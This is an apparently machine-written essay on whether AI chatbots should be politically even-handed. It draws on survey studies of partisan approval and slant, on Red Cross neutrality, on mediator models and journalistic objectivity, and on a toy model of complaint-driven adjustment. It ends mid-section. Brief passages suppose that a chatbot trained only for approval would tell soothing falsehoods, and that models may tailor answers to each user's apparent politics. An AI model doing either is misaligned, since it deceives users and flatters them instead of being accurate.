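The researchers chose 20 American controversies that depend mainly on values, including abortion, gun control, deportation and the minimum wage. For each issue, they used one standard survey question to divide participants into two sides. On abortion, for example, they divided participants by whether they thought it should be legal or illegal in all or most cases.

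They then collected ten questions per issue, nearly all adapted from Reddit posts, with wording that ranged from strongly supportive of a policy to strongly opposed. Each of the 200 questions received eight answers, making 1,600 in total. Five were the default answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three: one arguing for the policy, one arguing against it, and the balanced response, which had one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on tradeoffs and reasonable disagreement.

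Each of the 7,434 American participants stated a position on four issues and read one AI answer about each, without knowing which model had written it or what instructions the model had received. They rated their agreement with seven statements about each answer, such as "I approve of this AI response", which produced 208,152 ratings. The researchers converted these into scores from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree", with "agree" at 0.75. A score of 0.68 therefore means that the average rating was a little below "agree", not that 68% of people approved.

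The table gives the average approval for each kind of answer across the 20 issues.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced response | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
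| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

None of GPT's four answers beats another with both sides, so all four are on the frontier if we compare only these. The gap in approval between the two sides is 0.26 for the conservative answer, 0.28 for the liberal one, 0.12 for the default and 0.01 for the balanced response. The balanced response is therefore the one with maximum equal approval. Grok's default answer has the same small gap, but each side's approval of it was 0.08 lower than for the balanced response, so it is not on the frontier.

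These are averages, but the researchers also made the same comparison for each issue. The balanced response was on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues and had maximum equal approval on 12. No other kind of answer was best on more than three. Every issue had at least one kind of answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides.

The balanced response did this well because each side approved of it almost as much as an answer arguing for its own side. When GPT switched from arguing either the conservative or the liberal side to giving a balanced response, approval fell by 0.06 among people on that side and rose by 0.21 among people on the other. It also did well partly because people were fairly tolerant of answers they disagreed with. Even an answer that argued only for the other side scored just below 0.5, the midpoint of the scale.

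This helps the case for even-handedness against its strongest rival, a chatbot that mirrors each user's politics. If a chatbot gave every conservative the conservative answer and every liberal the liberal one, its approval would be about 0.745. The balanced response's approval is 0.685, only about 8% lower. A company might well accept that loss to have one product that both sides could consult together. A balanced chatbot would also leave fewer users very unhappy than one that argued for one side. Across all seven statements, participants gave an average score of 0.25 or less to 4% of balanced responses, compared with 7% of default answers and 14% of one-sided ones.

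The drop was even smaller when participants judged whether an answer was fair. On average, their agreement that it was fair was at most 2% lower for the balanced response than for an answer that argued for their own side. This is encouraging for a developer that wants to switch to balanced answers, but it is a problem for using such ratings as a test of fairness, because participants apparently thought an answer that made only their own side's case was about as fair as one that made both sides' cases. If trust follows judgments like these, it may not be warranted.

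### Where approval falls short

Some losses were much larger than the average. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced response than for the answer that argued their side. On moving money from the police to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower. Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to participants who disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant, who had read a balanced response about school vouchers, objected that there were "not two sides of this coin". Vallone and colleagues described the same objection to balance, and it comes from the people an even-handed chatbot is least likely to win over.

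Vouchers were nevertheless one of the easier issues. The best answers about vouchers and about whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech scored 0.70 with both sides. Abortion and healthcare were harder. Answers to politically or emotionally charged questions also scored lower than answers to neutral ones, so the users who feel most strongly may be the least likely to approve of a chatbot's answers.

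Stray guessed that only 20% of each side might approve of the best possible answer about genocide in Gaza. That guess remains untested because none of the 20 issues concerned a war. The Beirut case is much more like Gaza than like the minimum wage.

The two sides also included everyone who picked a position, however weakly they held it, and the sides did not match the two parties. Many participants held both liberal and conservative positions, and opinions about labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the general liberal-conservative divide. The "conservative side" on some issues must therefore have included many people who would not call themselves conservatives. Vallone and colleagues found no effect among lukewarm supporters of Carter and Reagan, so PARETO may mainly show that ordinary people with opinions can approve of the same answer. It is less informative about the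 committed minority, who may also be the most likely to complain.

Some remaining limits come from differences between the survey and ordinary chatbot use. Participants read answers to other people's questions, one answer at a time. People who ask their own questions and can argue with the replies might be less patient with a paragraph giving the other side's view. Participants also did not know which company's model they were reading, which makes the results a cleaner test of the wording, but users of real chatbots do know. Rand and his colleagues found that people's responses to Grok's fact-checks divided by party once they knew the fact-checks came from Grok.

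Approval also differs from trust. Stray and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted the model and would use it in future, and these ratings correlated strongly with approval. But participants gave all their ratings together, after reading a single answer. Lasting trust has to survive mistakes, bad publicity and accusations of bias, which a one-off survey cannot test. Participants also had no reason to game their ratings, as they might if companies used those ratings to adjust a model. The figures for single issues are less certain than the averages because they rest on about 190 participants for each kind of answer, split between the two sides.

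### Which way models lean

PARETO also provides evidence about the slant of models' default, unprompted answers. Liberals gave these answers higher scores than conservatives did for every model except Grok, for which the scores were almost equal, and the gap was widest for GPT. The gap probably comes mostly from the answers themselves, not from liberals being more generous to AI, because the two sides gave the balanced response nearly the same score. The slant also varied by issue. Most default answers about school vouchers and hate speech were more popular with conservatives, and Grok's answers leaned liberal on abortion but conservative on deportation.

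Andrew Hall and the political scientists Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer asked Americans directly about bias in AI answers. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared anonymous answers from 24 models head to head on 30 political topics, making 180,126 evaluations. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that participants saw nearly all the answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. They judged OpenAI's models to be four times as slanted as Google's. On average, they rated Google's and DeepSeek's models as statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

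One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from Alibaba answered no, because execution rules out a second chance. The answer did not mention victims' families or the possibility that executions deter crime, and participants saw it as left-leaning. They rated an answer from Google's Gemini as neutral and one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-leaning.

Democrats saw a left-wing slant in the models of seven of the eight companies, and Republicans saw a stronger left-wing slant than Democrats did in all eight. This is the relative form of the hostile media effect, in which the two sides agree on the direction of the slant but disagree on the amount. Under the absolute form, Democrats would have seen a right-wing slant. Hall reports in Free Systems that when the researchers repeated the study in late summer 2025, Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three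 of five major models. The slant is hard to dismiss as a conservative grievance, since Democrats had no obvious partisan motive for reporting it.

In June 2026, The Washington Post instead counted which arguments appeared in popular chatbots' answers to see whether they were balanced on controversial political matters (Hindi, 2026, *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*). According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 offered only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. Grok leaned left more often than not, and so did Arya, despite its conservative answers to Brookings' quizzes.

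Much of the 80% figure seems to come from the Post's instructions, which limited answers to 30 words and told the models to write at a ninth-grade level. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to repeat the test. With the Post's instructions, the results were similar. The share of GPT-5.5's answers with only left-leaning arguments fell to 62% without the word limit and to 34% with no instructions.

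The essay then removed questions on which one side had little support, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. It kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. On the remaining questions, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 15.8% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share fell from the Post's 43.3% to zero.

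Removing the word limit is an obvious improvement, because 30 words is too few to say much for both sides. Removing the fringe questions is more debatable. It is reasonable to say that few conservatives want a war of conquest, but setting the threshold at 30% is another decision about which views deserve consideration.

Counting arguments is also a weak test, since a chatbot can mention both sides and then endorse one. The author therefore had two newer AI models rescore the remaining answers. The models found at least some leftward preference in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's. GPT-5.5's lean was usually mild, with about two-thirds of its answers judged left of centre overall but only 10.5% solidly left-wing. The Post's headline figure was therefore too high as a measure of how often ChatGPT leaves out the other side in ordinary use.

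The lean also appears outside the United States. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) describes a test in which chatbots answered a questionnaire from Denmark's 2022 general election. All of them landed at or left of the political centre, close to parties such as the Social Democrats. Stephanie Brandl, one of the researchers, said colleagues in Germany, Norway and the Netherlands had found the same.

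Nobody has a settled explanation for the slant. The LessWrong essay suggests that models learn to defer to experts, whose views on subjects such as climate change and tariffs now count as liberal in the United States. Models also learn from texts written in many countries, including some where conservatives support public healthcare, and most of the people who train them live among liberals. If deference to experts fully explained the slant, a developer could remove it only by making answers less accurate. This defence of the slant is much weaker for questions about values, such as whether to keep the death penalty, and PARETO and Hall's study both concentrated on such questions.

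Companies have released newer models since these tests, so the rankings may be out of date. Gemini was among the more balanced models in all three American tests, but the evidence on Grok is mixed. Participants in Hall's study rated Grok among the most left-leaning models, while the two sides in PARETO liked it about equally.

### Reducing the slant

When Hall and his colleagues instructed models to be neutral, people, especially Republicans, perceived significantly less left-wing slant, and users were more satisfied, according to Polarization Research Lab. People also trusted the neutral answers more and, Harrison reports, were more likely to consider using the model that wrote them. This is closer to premise 3 than approval alone, but people were again reporting their opinion of a model after reading an answer, not whether they later relied on it.

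In PARETO, conservatives' approval rose by 0.08 and liberals' fell by 0.03 when GPT gave balanced responses instead of its default answers, which had suited liberals better. The change made the two sides' approval nearly equal, so a developer could defend it without appealing to which side had complained.

In Hall's study, the neutral answers tended to include words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex", so people may have been rewarding a cautious tone. If so, a developer could win trust by making a chatbot's wording more cautious without changing its slant.

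An experiment on news headlines suggests that changing the tone alone achieves little. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, showed 179 American Republicans ten opinion headlines, with their subheadings, from the liberal channel MSNBC, chosen because conservatives in a pilot study found them especially untrustworthy. Each participant saw some headlines in their original form and others in which an AI model had replaced emotive and moralising words with milder ones. The milder wording had no effect on how trustworthy the headlines seemed, whether they appeared to tell the whole story, or whether participants were willing to consider the headlines' perspective.

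In a second experiment, the AI also changed how the headlines framed the issue. Conservatives then found them more trustworthy and more complete, and were more willing to engage with them. Liberals did not react against the change, even though the rewriting diluted a message from their own side. So the bias people perceive depends at least partly on the text, not only on readers' political identities, and a writer can reduce it by framing the issue differently. However, the experiments covered only headlines from a liberal source, and liberals might respond differently to reframed conservative ones.

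Feroz and Kunst also had six OpenAI models simulate the participants, each with a demographic profile matched to a real person. The simulated conservatives responded well to the milder wording that had left real conservatives unmoved. In the second experiment, three of the models predicted a backlash among liberals that did not occur. These errors are a problem for developers because surveys on the scale of PARETO are expensive and companies change their models often. Stray and colleagues suggest testing new answers on simulated respondents, after checking the simulations against the human ratings they have published. Hall also hopes that AI could eventually predict how people will judge an answer, but he told Harrison in 2025 that it could not yet do so accurately.

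## Has neutrality kept other institutions trusted by all sides?

A one-off survey such as PARETO can't show whether even-handedness keeps people's trust over many years, and chatbots are too new to settle the question. But aid workers, mediators, scientists and journalists have long tried to stay out of political fights, partly to keep the trust of all sides, which is the reason AI companies now give for even-handedness.

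### The Red Cross

The Red Cross explicitly gives trust as its reason for staying neutral. Its Fundamental Principles, proclaimed in Vienna in 1965, forbid it to take sides in hostilities or join political, racial, religious or ideological controversies, in order "to continue to enjoy the confidence of all".

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) acts as an intermediary between warring parties. Its *Taking action not sides* (2022) describes neutrality as "an operational posture", not a moral position, meant to help aid workers reach people in distress on both sides of a front line. DT Next's *Why the world needs neutrals*, an opinion piece from inside the ICRC, reports that this access allowed staff to visit hundreds of prisoners of war on both sides of the war between Russia and Ukraine, though not all of them, and to take medicine to depleted clinics in Ethiopia during the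 Tigray conflict.

These are the ICRC's own accounts, and they don't separate neutrality from other reasons for letting its staff in. A government at war wants someone to visit its captured soldiers, and it can hardly expect that if it stops the ICRC from visiting the enemy soldiers it holds. Chatbot users have no similar bargain with each other.

Critics have long said that the ICRC stays silent to keep its access. By the autumn of 1942, its leaders in Geneva knew a good deal about the deportation and murder of Jews. On 14 October they considered a public appeal about violations of the laws of war and decided against it, partly because they feared it would endanger their work for prisoners of war. That work continued, but staying silent did almost nothing for people in the death camps, which the ICRC could not enter. The organisation has since described its conduct as a failure.

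In Ukraine, too, neutrality has not always secured access. In July 2022 an explosion killed dozens of Ukrainian prisoners at Olenivka, a prison under Russian control. The ICRC asked to visit but did not get in. Ukrainian leaders accused it of doing too little. ICRC's *Humanitarian neutrality in contemporary armed conflict* (2023) acknowledges that the war put pressure on the Red Cross to take sides and led people to question the ICRC's practice of dealing with each side in confidence. In *Interview with Nils Melzer*, the organisation's director of law replies that neutrality is a professional stance the ICRC needs in order to act as an intermediary, and that it does not express moral indifference to the cause of a conflict.

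The ICRC mainly needs the consent of governments and armed groups, and it can keep that consent while much of the public on one side is angry with it. Its record is therefore evidence of something narrower than "the confidence of all". A chatbot needs the public's trust, and it could stay out of controversies, as the ICRC does, only by refusing political questions altogether.

The Red Cross principle of impartiality is a better model. It requires aid workers to relieve suffering according to need alone, so it is fair to give one side much more aid if it has many more wounded. Similarly, a chatbot could be fair to both parties and still correct one party's supporters more often if they brought it more false claims.

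### When neutral mediators are hard to believe

To support the view that neutrality exists to maintain trust, Stray and colleagues cite works including a 2003 paper by the political scientist Andrew Kydd and a 1991 article by Sara Cobb and Janet Rifkin. Both are more critical of neutrality than the citations suggest.

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, built a mathematical model of a mediator who advises one side in a dispute to make a concession. Suppose countries A and B dispute a territory of size 1. A holds a share *s* and is content with it, while B might rather fight than accept the present division. A proposes to keep a share *x* and leave B the rest. If B rejects the offer, they fight, and A wins everything with probability *p*, which is smaller than *s*. War would cost B an amount *c*, so B accepts the offer only if its share is at least as good as what it expects from fighting:

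1 − *x* ≥ 1 − *p* − *c*

A doesn't know the cost *c*. If it is low, B will fight unless A concedes something. If it is high, B is bluffing and will accept the status quo. A can't find out by asking, because B would claim to be ready to fight either way.

The mediator has fallible evidence about B's costs and can tell A what it suggests. Her payoff is *bx* if the countries settle and *bp* − *m* if they fight, where *b* is her bias toward A and *m* is her loss from war. If she doesn't care who gets the territory, *b* is zero, and she cares only about avoiding war.

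If A believes that B is bluffing, A will concede less, which makes war more likely. The unbiased mediator therefore wants to say that B will fight, whatever her evidence suggests. A can work this out, so A learns nothing from what she says.

Kydd's illustrative values show how strong this temptation can be. A holds 0.6 of the territory and would win a war with probability 0.4. War would reduce A's and the mediator's payoffs by 0.3 each, and B's by anything from 0 to 0.4. The mediator's evidence is wrong 40% of the time. Suppose it suggests that B is bluffing, and A will believe whatever she reports. If she reports the evidence truthfully, A does best to offer a split in which it keeps 0.50, and she should expect a 20% chance of war. If she lies, A keeps only about 0.42, and the chance of war falls to about 3%.

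With these values, the mediator benefits from reporting honestly only if *b* is above about 0.78, where 1 means that she values A's share as much as A does. But if *b* is above about 1.38, she has the opposite temptation, and will tell A that B is bluffing even when her evidence suggests that B will fight. A can therefore believe a mediator who is partial to A, as long as she is not too partial, because A knows that she would have preferred not to recommend a concession.

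Kydd illustrates this with two attempts at mediation. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to give it even if it were false. In 1999 Russia's envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, went to Belgrade while Russian officials were warning Slobodan Milosevic that NATO might invade, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Kydd attributes the mediation's success to Russia's known sympathy for Serbia, although he notes that another scholar disputes both the sympathy and the importance of the threat.

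This fits He and colleagues' finding that politically distant chatbots were less persuasive about unwelcome true headlines. People may accept bad news more readily from a source they think would have preferred to give them good news.

The model covers only one of a mediator's jobs, and the answer changes when the job is to convince two enemies that they can trust each other. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd, 2006) finds that a mediator who favours one side is ineffective at this, at least if the parties meet her only once, because she would vouch for her own side even if she knew it planned to cheat. A mediator who cares only about cooperation also fails, because she would vouch for everybody. The mediator who can succeed cares about the issue, prefers a moderate settlement, and is not too averse to conflict. An earlier version, *The Honest Broker* (Kydd, 2005), calls the crucial quality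 "exploitation aversion", which means that the mediator would rather have no deal than one in which either side cheats the other.

*Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* (2006) combines a similar model with statistical evidence from international disputes, and both indicate that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones. This is compatible with the result of Kydd's 2003 model because the mediators in the two models want different things. The impartial mediator in the 2006 model has a stake in a compromise, since she prefers an outcome between the two settlements under discussion, while Kydd's unbiased mediator doesn't care what the settlement is.

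The important warning for AI is the mediator who wants only agreement. A chatbot trained only to win approval would be similar, because its training would reward any answer that pleased people, true or not. Aiming for equal approval from both sides would not solve this, since a soothing falsehood might please both. The chatbot would need some standard that its developer would not give up for approval, and accuracy is the obvious candidate.

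Kydd also assumes that mediators have no intrinsic commitment to honesty. A mediator who would not lie could be both unbiased and useful, provided the parties knew she was honest. AI companies say they train their models to be honest, but a user who already suspects a company of partisanship has little reason to believe it.

### Neutrality inside the room

Cobb and Rifkin studied how mediators talk about neutrality and what happens in their sessions. They found that mediators use the word for two kinds of conduct that can conflict. Impartiality means keeping their own opinions and preferences out of the dispute. Equidistance means helping each party in turn to make its case, which involves briefly taking that party's side. A mediator who helps a hesitant speaker is practising equidistance, but the other party may well see it as favouritism.

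An even-handed chatbot has to keep its opinions to itself and yet argue almost any position on request. Someone who saw only one of its essays could easily think it was campaigning. Feer (1992), in *On Toward a New Discourse for Mediation*, disputes the assumption that neutrality includes equidistance, which means helping each side make its case. Dropping equidistance would remove the conflict, but it would make the chatbot much less useful to people who want help with an argument.

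Cobb and Rifkin also argue that the order of speaking matters. The party who speaks first describes the problem and each person's role in it, often blaming the other party. The second party then tends to spend its time answering the accusation instead of telling its own story. A session can therefore be unequal even if the mediator gives both parties equal time and never interrupts.

With a chatbot, the user always speaks first and the other side is absent. Some of the PARETO questions were strongly partisan, and a balanced answer to such a question may give each side a paragraph but still describe the problem as the questioner did. Checking that both sides get equal length would not detect this. Mulcahy (2001), in *The possibilities and desirability of mediator neutrality*, used a study of community mediation to question whether neutrality is possible or desirable, and suggested that requiring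 it might work against fairness.

### Insiders whom both sides trust

Some mediators earn trust without claiming to be neutral. Wehr and Lederach (1991), in *Mediating Conflict in Central America*, distinguish the "outsider-neutral", who has no connection with a conflict, from the "insider-partial", who comes from within it. People trust the insider because of a personal connection that existed before the mediation and will continue after it.

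Their main example is the war between Nicaragua's Sandinista government and the Indians of the Caribbean coast, which began in 1981. The government removed whole villages and relocated nearly 20,000 people (Mehuron 1991, *Nicaragua's Homegrown Agents of Peace*). In 1987 leaders of the Indian resistance asked the Moravian Church, the main church on the coast, to open a channel to the government. The Sandinistas accepted because they had built good relations with the Moravians earlier in the decade. Direct talks began in January 1988, with Moravian leaders and a Protestant charity as mediators. The talks broke down three times before the two sides agreed on a ceasefire later that year. John Paul Lederach himself was the only foreigner on the mediation team.

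Kydd's work on repeated encounters helps explain why such mediators can succeed. A mediator who vouches for someone who then cheats may never get to mediate again, which gives even a somewhat biased mediator a reason to be honest. That reason is weaker if her bias is strong or she cares little about future work. In his 2005 paper, Kydd suggests that Bill Clinton had little reason to care about future work at Camp David in 2000, because success would have brought him enormous rewards and he was unlikely to mediate anything as important again. The Moravian pastors, by contrast, would have to live among the people they had advised.

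Evidence from international mediation is mixed. *Regional Organisations and International Mediation*, by Elgström, Bercovitch and Skau, compares mediation between 1945 and 1995 by regional organisations, which are usually insiders, and by the United Nations. Regional organisations achieved at least a ceasefire or partial settlement in 42.1% of cases, against 32.1% for the UN. The figures don't separate types of conflict, so the UN may have had harder cases. In Liberia and Sierra Leone, the West African organisation ECOWAS helped produce peace agreements, but its reputation for taking sides disrupted its mediation. The paper recommends "impartial insiders", who have close ties to the parties but favour nobody in the talks or the settlement.

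These cases give little support to an openly partisan chatbot. The Moravians had close ties to the Indians, but the Sandinistas trusted them too. A partisan chatbot such as Gab's Arya has no such relationship with the other side, so its developer would need some substitute for years of acquaintance to earn it broad trust. Stroup (2026) argues in *Constructing the Legitimacy of Mediators* that mediators build legitimacy in specific relationships rather than having it as a fixed attribute. If so, no style of answer could guarantee a chatbot's legitimacy.

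### When a scientific journal takes sides

In October 2020, the editors of the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Floyd Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how the endorsement affected the journal's standing. In the summer of 2021, he recruited 4,260 Americans and randomly assigned some to read about the endorsement.

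Trump supporters who read about the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less than those who did not. They were also considerably less likely to ask for *Nature* articles about vaccine efficacy when Zhang offered them, and they trusted scientists in general less. Biden supporters' trust rose slightly at most, and Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

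This is strong evidence for premise 3 because Zhang measured what people did as well as what they said. The editors' endorsement lost them readers on the other side during a pandemic and gained them almost nothing. *Nature*'s editors still defended the decision after the study appeared, arguing that silence was not an option when a candidate threatened science. Zhang's results don't refute that argument, since someone can think an endorsement is right even if it loses readers.

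An endorsement is also much easier to notice than the residual slant in a chatbot's answers. It is more like a public statement by an AI company or its executives. DiGiuseppe and Robison's messages about ChatGPT and Sam Altman had a similar effect, though on supporters of both parties.

Zhang's Biden supporters barely reacted, but other research suggests that taking sides can make even people who agree with an institution trust it less. In *Even When Ideologies Align, People Distrust Politicized Institutions*, Cory Clark and colleagues (2023) asked Americans about a wide range of institutions and professions. People tended to trust an institution less if they thought political values influenced its work, even when those values were close to their own. If this applies to AI, a company that made its chatbot partisan would lose trust on one side without reliably gaining it on the other.

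Part of this pattern may reflect reverse causation, because people who already distrust an institution may be quicker to call it political. The pattern is also hard to reconcile with He and colleagues' finding that most people picked the chatbot that leaned their way. Perhaps people enjoy a partisan source while doubting that it is fair. A company could then profit from a partisan chatbot even if its users would trust an even-handed one more.

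### Objectivity as a ritual

Journalists have tried to earn trust from all sides by following procedures that make their reports look objective. In *Objectivity as Strategic Ritual*, the sociologist Gaye Tuchman (1972) describes these procedures as protection for reporters, who work to deadlines and face angry readers, critical editors and libel suits. Reporters who have quoted both sides, put contentious words in quotation marks and cited supporting facts can point to those steps when someone complains. Tuchman calls this a ritual because the procedures are only loosely connected to objectivity, their supposed goal.

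In one of her examples, a senator says that the United States has fallen behind the Soviet Union in a certain type of missile. The reporter can't check this before the deadline, but he can truthfully report that the senator said it and find somebody in authority who disagrees. This protects the newspaper from the charge of bias but leaves the reader with two contradictory claims and no way to choose between them.

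PARETO's balanced response used a similar formula. Its closing sentence on reasonable disagreement protects a company from complaints whether or not the rest of the response is any good. But Tuchman's criticism is weaker for the questions in that survey, because they were mainly about values. A reader deciding what to think about the death penalty needs the main arguments on each side, and no reporter or chatbot could settle the question by checking one more fact. On factual questions, a chatbot can often look up the evidence, and when it can, it should not leave the reader with two contradictory claims.

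The ritual of objectivity has not kept American journalism trusted by both parties. According to Gallup, 72% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the news media in 1976. By 2025 the figure was 28% overall and 8% among Republicans. The decline is evidence that careful procedures are not enough to preserve trust once a political party has turned against an institution. It doesn't prove that objectivity failed, because many outlets abandoned it, politicians attacked the press, and committed partisans tend to see bias even in balanced reports.

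### What is different about AI

A mediator's reputation keeps her honest only if the parties can find out when she has misled them. Newspapers face a similar check because rivals and critics can read a slanted article. Usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer. If models adapt to whoever seems to be asking, as Törnberg and Schimmel argue, two neighbours could each find a chatbot fair without knowing that it had told them incompatible things. The ICRC also works in confidence, but each government can see what ICRC delegates do in its prisons and can shut them out.

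A mistake by an AI company can affect far more people than a mistake by a mediator. Disputants who lose faith in a mediator can look for another, and the damage mostly stays within one conflict. When a company adjusts a popular chatbot, it may alter answers for millions of people on hundreds of subjects at once. That scale also makes some kinds of slant easier to find than they were with Haig, because researchers can put one question to a model a thousand times and compare the answers.

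Private ownership gives companies mixed incentives. The Red Cross principles rule out any desire for gain, whereas an AI company must please investors, large customers and governments. Its commercial interests may still favour even-handedness, because it wants customers in both parties and, like Kydd's repeat mediator, has future business to protect. But a company that needs everyone's business is also like the mediator who wants a deal too much. It may lose more business by giving an accurate answer that infuriates one side than by giving a vague one that nobody minds.

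## How could seeking everyone's trust reward the side that complains most?

In August 1992 Rich Bond, chairman of the Republican Party, explained to *The Washington Post* why Republicans complained so much about the press. "There is some strategy to it," he said. He coached children's basketball and baseball teams, and had noticed that great coaches try to "work the refs" in the hope that "maybe the ref will cut you a little slack next time." The syndicated column *GOP's 'Coaches' Work the Media 'Refs'* (The Seattle Times, 1992) quotes the remark at length, and a newsletter from the media watchdog FAIR (1992) dates the Post's article to 20 August.

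Both of these sources were also complaints about the press from the left. The column objected that television networks called trade unions and environmentalists "special interests" but not the corporations that backed Republicans. FAIR objected that in two weeks major newspapers had run 292 stories mentioning Bill Clinton and the draft, while neglecting President Bush's part in the Iran-Contra affair. So either side can use the tactic Bond described.

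Complaints like these can also be sincere. In October 1992, the Los Angeles Times observed that candidates who trail in the polls often attack the media, but that Republican resentment seemed to go deeper. At the party's 1964 convention, former President Eisenhower condemned "sensation seeking columnists", and the delegates turned to face the press seats and roared. An essay from the Hoover Institution treats it as a fact that the press is liberal in every Western democracy.

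### The charge against AI companies

Within months of ChatGPT's release, an essay in Flux by someone who helped create Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, argued that conservatives were using the same methods on AI companies that had already worked on newspapers and social media. The New Republic (2026) makes the same accusation, and says that "neutral" under such pressure "moves wherever the loudest complaint puts it".

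These critics have conservatives in mind, but their charge that seeking trust rewards complaint applies whichever party complains, and whether or not it is honest. A company that wants cross-partisan trust has to find out who distrusts its chatbot, and complaints are the easiest sign to gather and the most visible. It can try to win back an angry side by moving the chatbot's answers toward that side. The contented side will probably put up with a small move away from its own views. Both sides can then see that they gain more by complaining than by being content. A company that didn't care about trust wouldn't have this weakness, so the charge is an objection to the argument from trust itself.

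### A small model

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the mechanism. It does not describe how any real company adjusts its chatbot.

Let *x* be the chatbot's slant, from −1 (the left's ideal) to +1 (the right's ideal). Zero is the midpoint between the two ideals, which need not be the most accurate or the fairest position. Each side complains more the further the chatbot is from its own ideal:

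complaints from the left = *a*(1 + *x*)

complaints from the right = *b*(1 − *x*)

Here *a* and *b* are each side's readiness to complain, meaning how many complaints a given distance provokes. A company that wants both sides to be equally satisfied might adjust the chatbot until the two numbers match. Setting them equal and solving for *x* gives

*x* = (*b* − *a*) / (*a* + *b*)

| Left's readiness *a* | Right's readiness *b* | Slant *x* | Complaints from each side |
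|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | +1/3 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1 | −1/3 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose the two sides are equally ready to complain and the chatbot is midway between their ideals. If the right becomes twice as ready to complain, the company receives two complaints from the right for every one from the left. It then moves the chatbot a third of the way from the midpoint to the right's ideal, where the numbers match again. If the left had become twice as ready instead, the company would have moved the chatbot just as far left.

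The left can undo the right's gain by also complaining twice as readily. The chatbot then returns to the midpoint, but each side makes twice as many complaints as it did at the start. If the company treats complaints as a sign of distrust, it will conclude that both sides trust the chatbot much less, although its answers are the same as before. If only one side then goes back to complaining less, the chatbot will move toward the other side.

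Only the effort of complaining limits this escalation. Suppose each unit of readiness to complain takes effort *c*, which each side weighs against the slant it wins. Both sides then settle at a readiness of 1/(2*c*), where neither can do better by changing its own level alone. If *c* is 0.1, both settle at 5. If complaining takes half as much effort, both settle at 10, and the chatbot's position doesn't change.

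The hostile media effect increases the slant that results when one side is readier to complain. If each side sees the chatbot as further from its ideal than it really is, by an amount *h*, the slant becomes (1 + *h*)(*b* − *a*)/(*a* + *b*). With *h* at 0.5 and the right twice as ready to complain as the left, the chatbot ends up halfway to the right's ideal instead of a third of the way. When the two sides are equally ready to complain, the misperception leads to more complaints without creating a slant.

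Minimising total complaints would be a worse rule for a company than matching complaints from the two sides. The company would move the chatbot all the way to the ideal of whichever side complained more readily, even if the difference was tiny, because each step toward that side would prevent slightly more complaints than it caused.

### Can accusations grow when bias doesn't?

The model assumes that a side can become readier to complain while the content stays the same. The best-known evidence for this comes from American newspapers and television. *Elite Cues and Media Bias in Presidential Campaigns* (Watts, Domke and colleagues, 1999) studied the elections of 1988, 1992 and 1996, a period when more of the public came to see the news media as biased, especially in a liberal direction. It compared this trend with the balance of favourable and unfavourable coverage of the candidates, and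 with the amount of coverage about media bias itself.

The growing coverage of media bias as a topic explained the rise in perceived liberal bias, while the balance of candidate coverage did not. Most of the increased claims of bias came from conservative elites, who described the whole industry as liberal. Domke et al. (1999) studied the same elections in a companion paper, *The politics of conservative elites and the "liberal media" argument*, and concluded that these claims were at least partly strategic, much as Bond had said.

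The press helped spread the accusation by reporting it. A news organisation that wants to be fair can hardly refuse to cover its critics, so its effort to be even-handed may make people trust it less.

The study is limited as evidence about bias, because journalists could treat two candidates equally and still choose stories about taxes or abortion that helped one party. Three elections also can't show whether accusations cause distrust, since politicians may accuse the press more when voters already distrust it. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment with ChatGPT is stronger evidence on this second point, because they assigned the accusations at random.

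Pat Riley, coach and general manager of the Miami Heat basketball team, accused two referees, Steve Javie and Derrick Stafford, of bias. Rodenberg's *Perception ≠ Reality* examined nine years of the team's games and found that neither referee had shown systematic bias against the Heat, who did slightly better than predicted in the games Javie officiated. Riley may have believed what he said, but if the league had treated his complaint as proof, it would have corrected a fault that did not exist.

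### Do referees give in?

Complaints can shift judgments only if the people judging respond to them. Referees are a good test because many face pressure from one side, and researchers can compare their decisions with and without that pressure.

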